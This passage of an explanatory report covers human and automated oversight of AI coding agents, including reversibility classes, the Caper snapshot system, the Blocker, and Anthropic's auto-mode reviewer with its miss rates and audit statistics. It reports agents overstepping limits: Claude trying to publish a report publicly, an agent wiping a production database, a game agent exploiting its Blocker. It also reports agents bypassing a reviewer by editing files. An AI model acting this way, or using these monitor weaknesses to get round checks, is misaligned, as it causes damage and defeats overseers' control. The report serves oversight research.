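This works only if the agent recognizes a departure from the plan and asks about it. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Even a step that was in the plan can have effects the overseer didn't expect. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that clears out old build files and recompiles a program. Each project has its own file defining what "clean" means, so the same command can delete only the build files in one project but also delete the source code in another.

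### Acting freely where a mistake is reversible

An agent escalates less often if it asks only about actions it can't undo. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a simple version, in which developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The agent asks before uploading a file but not before scrolling a page. A click might be irreversible, so a language model decides whether the user needs to approve it.

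Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort actions into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable at a limited cost, hard to recover from, and irreversible. An action is restorable only if it meets three conditions:

- A complete record of the earlier state exists.
- The agent or its user can put that state back without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen the change or acted on it.

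They classified 62% of 536 software tools that agents use as "no effect" and 6% as "restorable". By default, their system asks a human before an agent uses any of the other 32%.

Letting an agent make restorable changes without asking didn't reduce the number of questions in one test. The test applied such a system to recordings of 1,209 ordinary agent runs, containing 8,761 actions. The system would have asked 1,904 times, nine more than a simple rule that distinguishes only between reading and writing. Almost none of the changes in these runs counted as restorable. The saving therefore depends on how much of an agent's work can be reliably undone. Programming is a favourable case, and Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without review because version control keeps a record of the changes.

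People also disagree about what is reversible. Sufi reviewed 148 of the classifications with help from an AI model and agreed with only 75. Sufi's rating was more cautious in 67 of the other 73. The disagreements came partly from different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it.

An undo can also fail in ways its label doesn't show. For example, it can't make people forget a message they have read. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring the old version of a file always erased any edits a colleague had made since. Reopening a browser tab that an agent had closed brought back unsaved text from a simple form in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari.

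In April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database and all the backups of PocketOS, a rental-management platform. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, so one command could erase both. A designer who had labelled the deletion reversible because backups existed would have been wrong.

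A safer approach is to set up a way to undo each action before the agent takes it. Wu, Chen and colleagues built a system called Caper that saves a snapshot of an isolated workspace and runs each command there. A second AI model then looks at what changed and either keeps the result or restores the snapshot. They tested it on 682 coding tasks in which a careless approach does damage. With Caper, 6.7% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.7% when the agent needed no approval. Another system showed the agent its changes after each command and left it to undo any mistakes. Harm occurred in 21.2% of tasks with that system, no better than with no approval, partly because an agent can't take back a password it has already sent. Caper can't undo effects outside the workspace either, so it blocks network access while a command runs.

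### A program that learns when to say no

A stand-in is software that answers the agent's questions in place of the overseer. The agent may ask as often as before, but fewer of its questions reach a person. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested an early version in *Trial without Error* (2017), on agents learning three Atari games. For about the first four and a half hours, a person watched every frame and blocked any move that would lead to a "catastrophe", such as the Coyote catching Road Runner on the first level. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions, and it replaced the person.

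In Pong and Space Invaders, where the catastrophes were simple to recognize, the Blocker prevented all of them. In Road Runner it reduced deaths from 5 to 0.1 per 1,000 frames.

An earlier Blocker for Road Runner had failed. The agent could score more points by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level. The Blocker stopped the usual ways of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to go to the top right corner of the screen and wait for the Coyote. Saunders and colleagues presume that this position looked too different from the Blocker's training examples. They spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate to a twentieth. An agent that learns by trial and error can find a stand-in's mistakes without looking for them if those mistakes lead to reward.

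Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed to train a Blocker as

time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

For Pong, the person spent 0.8 seconds on each label and labeled about 166 observations for each of 120 examples of catastrophe, which took a little over four hours. Each label counts as a query, so the person answered about 20,000. The safer an agent already is, the longer a person has to watch it to collect examples of danger. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the catastrophe, it attempted one only about once in 100,000 observations. If it had been that careful from the start, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, the estimate is at least a year.

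Some recent robotics research keeps a person available for this reason. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a learned model, standing in for a human, decides when to interrupt a robot, corrects it and hands back control, but a person can still take over.

### Anthropic's automated reviewer

The reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode doesn't need a person to label thousands of frames, because it is a general-purpose language model with written instructions. Anthropic described the design in March 2026. Reading, searching and editing files inside the project go ahead without review. The reviewer checks everything else, including shell commands and web requests, in two stages:

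1. A fast filter gives a yes or no and leans toward blocking. It flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones.
2. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons about it more carefully. This brings false blocks down to 0.4%, but misses rise to 17%.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The agent therefore can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and hostile instructions on a web page can't reach the reviewer directly. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask the user.

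In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't given permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* also warns that the reviewer may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous.

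Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, using 128 requests that left the target, scope or risk unclear. Apollo Research, an AI safety company working with Anthropic, instead inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of these attacks to improve the reviewer, which reduced its miss rate from 12% to 7%.

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
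|---|---|---|
| Real actions by Anthropic employees' agents | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not reported |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after improvements | 7% | Not reported |
| Ji and colleagues, actions the reviewer saw | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions that changed something | 81.0% | Not reported |

Ji and colleagues don't see their results as contradicting Anthropic's, because they made their requests ambiguous on purpose. But they also found that agents could bypass the reviewer by editing project files, since the design lets reversible edits through without review. These edits made up more than a third of the actions that changed something. When the usual command for a job wasn't available, agents often got the same result by editing a file.

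Wu, Chen and colleagues compared auto mode with their own system, Caper, using an OpenAI model as auto mode's reviewer. On their 682 tasks, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode, about five points less than with no approval. In a second test, they hid destructive code inside tools that the user had asked the agent to run. With auto mode, 62.7% of those tasks ended in harm, compared with 7.8% with Caper. A reviewer that reads only the command, whether a model or a person, can't see what the tool will do.

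*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, as a replacement for user approval. The reviewer checks only actions that would leave the agent's restricted workspace, and approves about 99% of them. According to OpenAI, sessions stop for a person roughly 200 times less often than with manual approval. For the 100 agents in the previous section, the same reduction would cut 300 questions an hour to 1.5.

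### Starting from recorded decisions

Plaut and colleagues expect recorded demonstrations to reduce how many questions their agent asks, but they haven't yet proved by how much. If situations vary along ten dimensions, each divided into ten parts, a million recorded decisions can cover at most one in 10,000 of the combinations. Records will therefore help most if the agent's work stays close to situations people have already dealt with. The records would also have to replace the random questions the algorithm uses for training.

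The evidence so far comes from simpler problems. Wu and colleagues surveyed people about sharing personal data and used the answers to build a model that predicts what each person will allow. Given only details such as a person's age, education and attitude to privacy, the model was right 66.9% of the time. Adding that person's decisions about one to four tasks raised this to 77.7%, and a full history of four to 16 tasks raised it to 85.1%.

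Even with the full history, the model would have granted 15.2% of the requests that people wanted to refuse. When it decided only the requests it was most confident about, it was right 94.4% of the time, but people had to answer the other 74% of requests. The test included only decisions that people wanted to apply always, so less settled preferences would probably be harder to predict.

Past decisions can mislead an agent when the context changes. One participant was generally willing to share data for travel and health but not for finance or shopping, and the model predicted that person's decisions correctly only 49% of the time. Records of past decisions also include people's mistakes. A stand-in trained to imitate the testers in Anthropic's August experiment, who approved most of the dangerous commands, would learn to approve them too.

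### Is a stand-in better than a person?

The best argument for stand-ins is that they don't get tired or bored. In the August experiment, Anthropic's reviewer stopped far more dangerous commands than the testers did, and its performance didn't decline over a session. Stand-ins are also fast. Caper's reviewer typically decides in about three seconds.

Critics worry that a stand-in reviewer will make the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose 1% of the actions an agent proposes are dangerous, and the reviewer misses 10% of dangerous actions overall. If their mistakes are unrelated, one action in 1,000 does harm. But if the agent goes wrong mainly when a request is ambiguous, and the reviewer misreads 70% of ambiguous requests, as in Ji and colleagues' test, seven in 1,000 do harm.

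Retries can make this worse. Suppose an agent keeps proposing dangerous actions until auto mode's reviewer has blocked three in a row. If the reviewer has an independent 17% chance of missing each action, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.83³ = 43%. Most agents will look for a safer route after a block, so this is closer to a worst case than a typical one.

Neither side has compared a stand-in with a rested, well-informed person who reads every request. Stand-ins do well when an action is dangerous whatever the user meant, such as sending passwords to a stranger, but badly when the danger depends on what the user intended. This suggests that a stand-in should ask the user in the second kind of case, which one answer can often settle. Asking instead of guessing would require more human answers, but it would avoid the stand-in's most common mistake.

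### How many decisions people must audit

A stand-in needs human answers even after training, because someone has to check how often it misses a dangerous action. If its true miss rate is *p*, it catches *n* dangerous cases in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *p* is below 1%, an auditor needs 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which takes 299 dangerous cases without a miss. To be equally confident that *p* is below 0.1%, the auditor needs about 3,000.

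The stand-in's miss rate has to be well below 1% for it to pass reliably. A stand-in that misses one case in 200 has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without a miss. An auditor who decides in advance to allow one miss needs 473 cases, and one who allows two needs 628.

Anthropic's 52 real cases are too few for a bound like this. The 17% miss rate is consistent with a true rate from about 9% to 30%, and even zero misses would have shown only that the true rate was below 5.6%.

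The cases also have to differ. Anthropic commissioned a test in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against its latest models in auto mode. If all 720 were independent, that would put the success rate below 0.4%. But the testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and 72 independent cases can only put the rate below about 4%. The test is also weak evidence about the reviewer, since only 0.09% of the attacks worked on the same models without it. Willison wrote that he would like more independent confirmation.

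Finding 300 dangerous cases can take far more work than judging them. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, an auditor has to check about 300,000 randomly chosen actions, which takes 2,500 hours at 30 seconds each. Checking only the actions flagged by a cautious filter, with the same error rates as the first stage of Anthropic's reviewer, would cut that to about 230 hours, but the result wouldn't cover the 6.6% of dangerous actions that the filter doesn't flag.

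Auditors can plant dangerous requests instead. This takes only 300 cases, but it measures performance just on the kinds of danger the auditors thought of. Also, if an auditor and a stand-in both mistake a dangerous action for a harmless one, the error isn't counted, and the stand-in looks safer than it is.

Unlike the number of questions, the size of an audit doesn't grow with the number of agents. The 100 agents in the earlier example would take 1,000 hours to ask 300,000 questions, so a random audit of that size would save human effort only if the stand-in were used for longer than that, or about six weeks of nonstop work. With 10,000 agents doing similar work, the audit would start saving effort after ten hours. A new model, a new reviewer or a different kind of task could change the miss rate, and the auditors would then have to start again.
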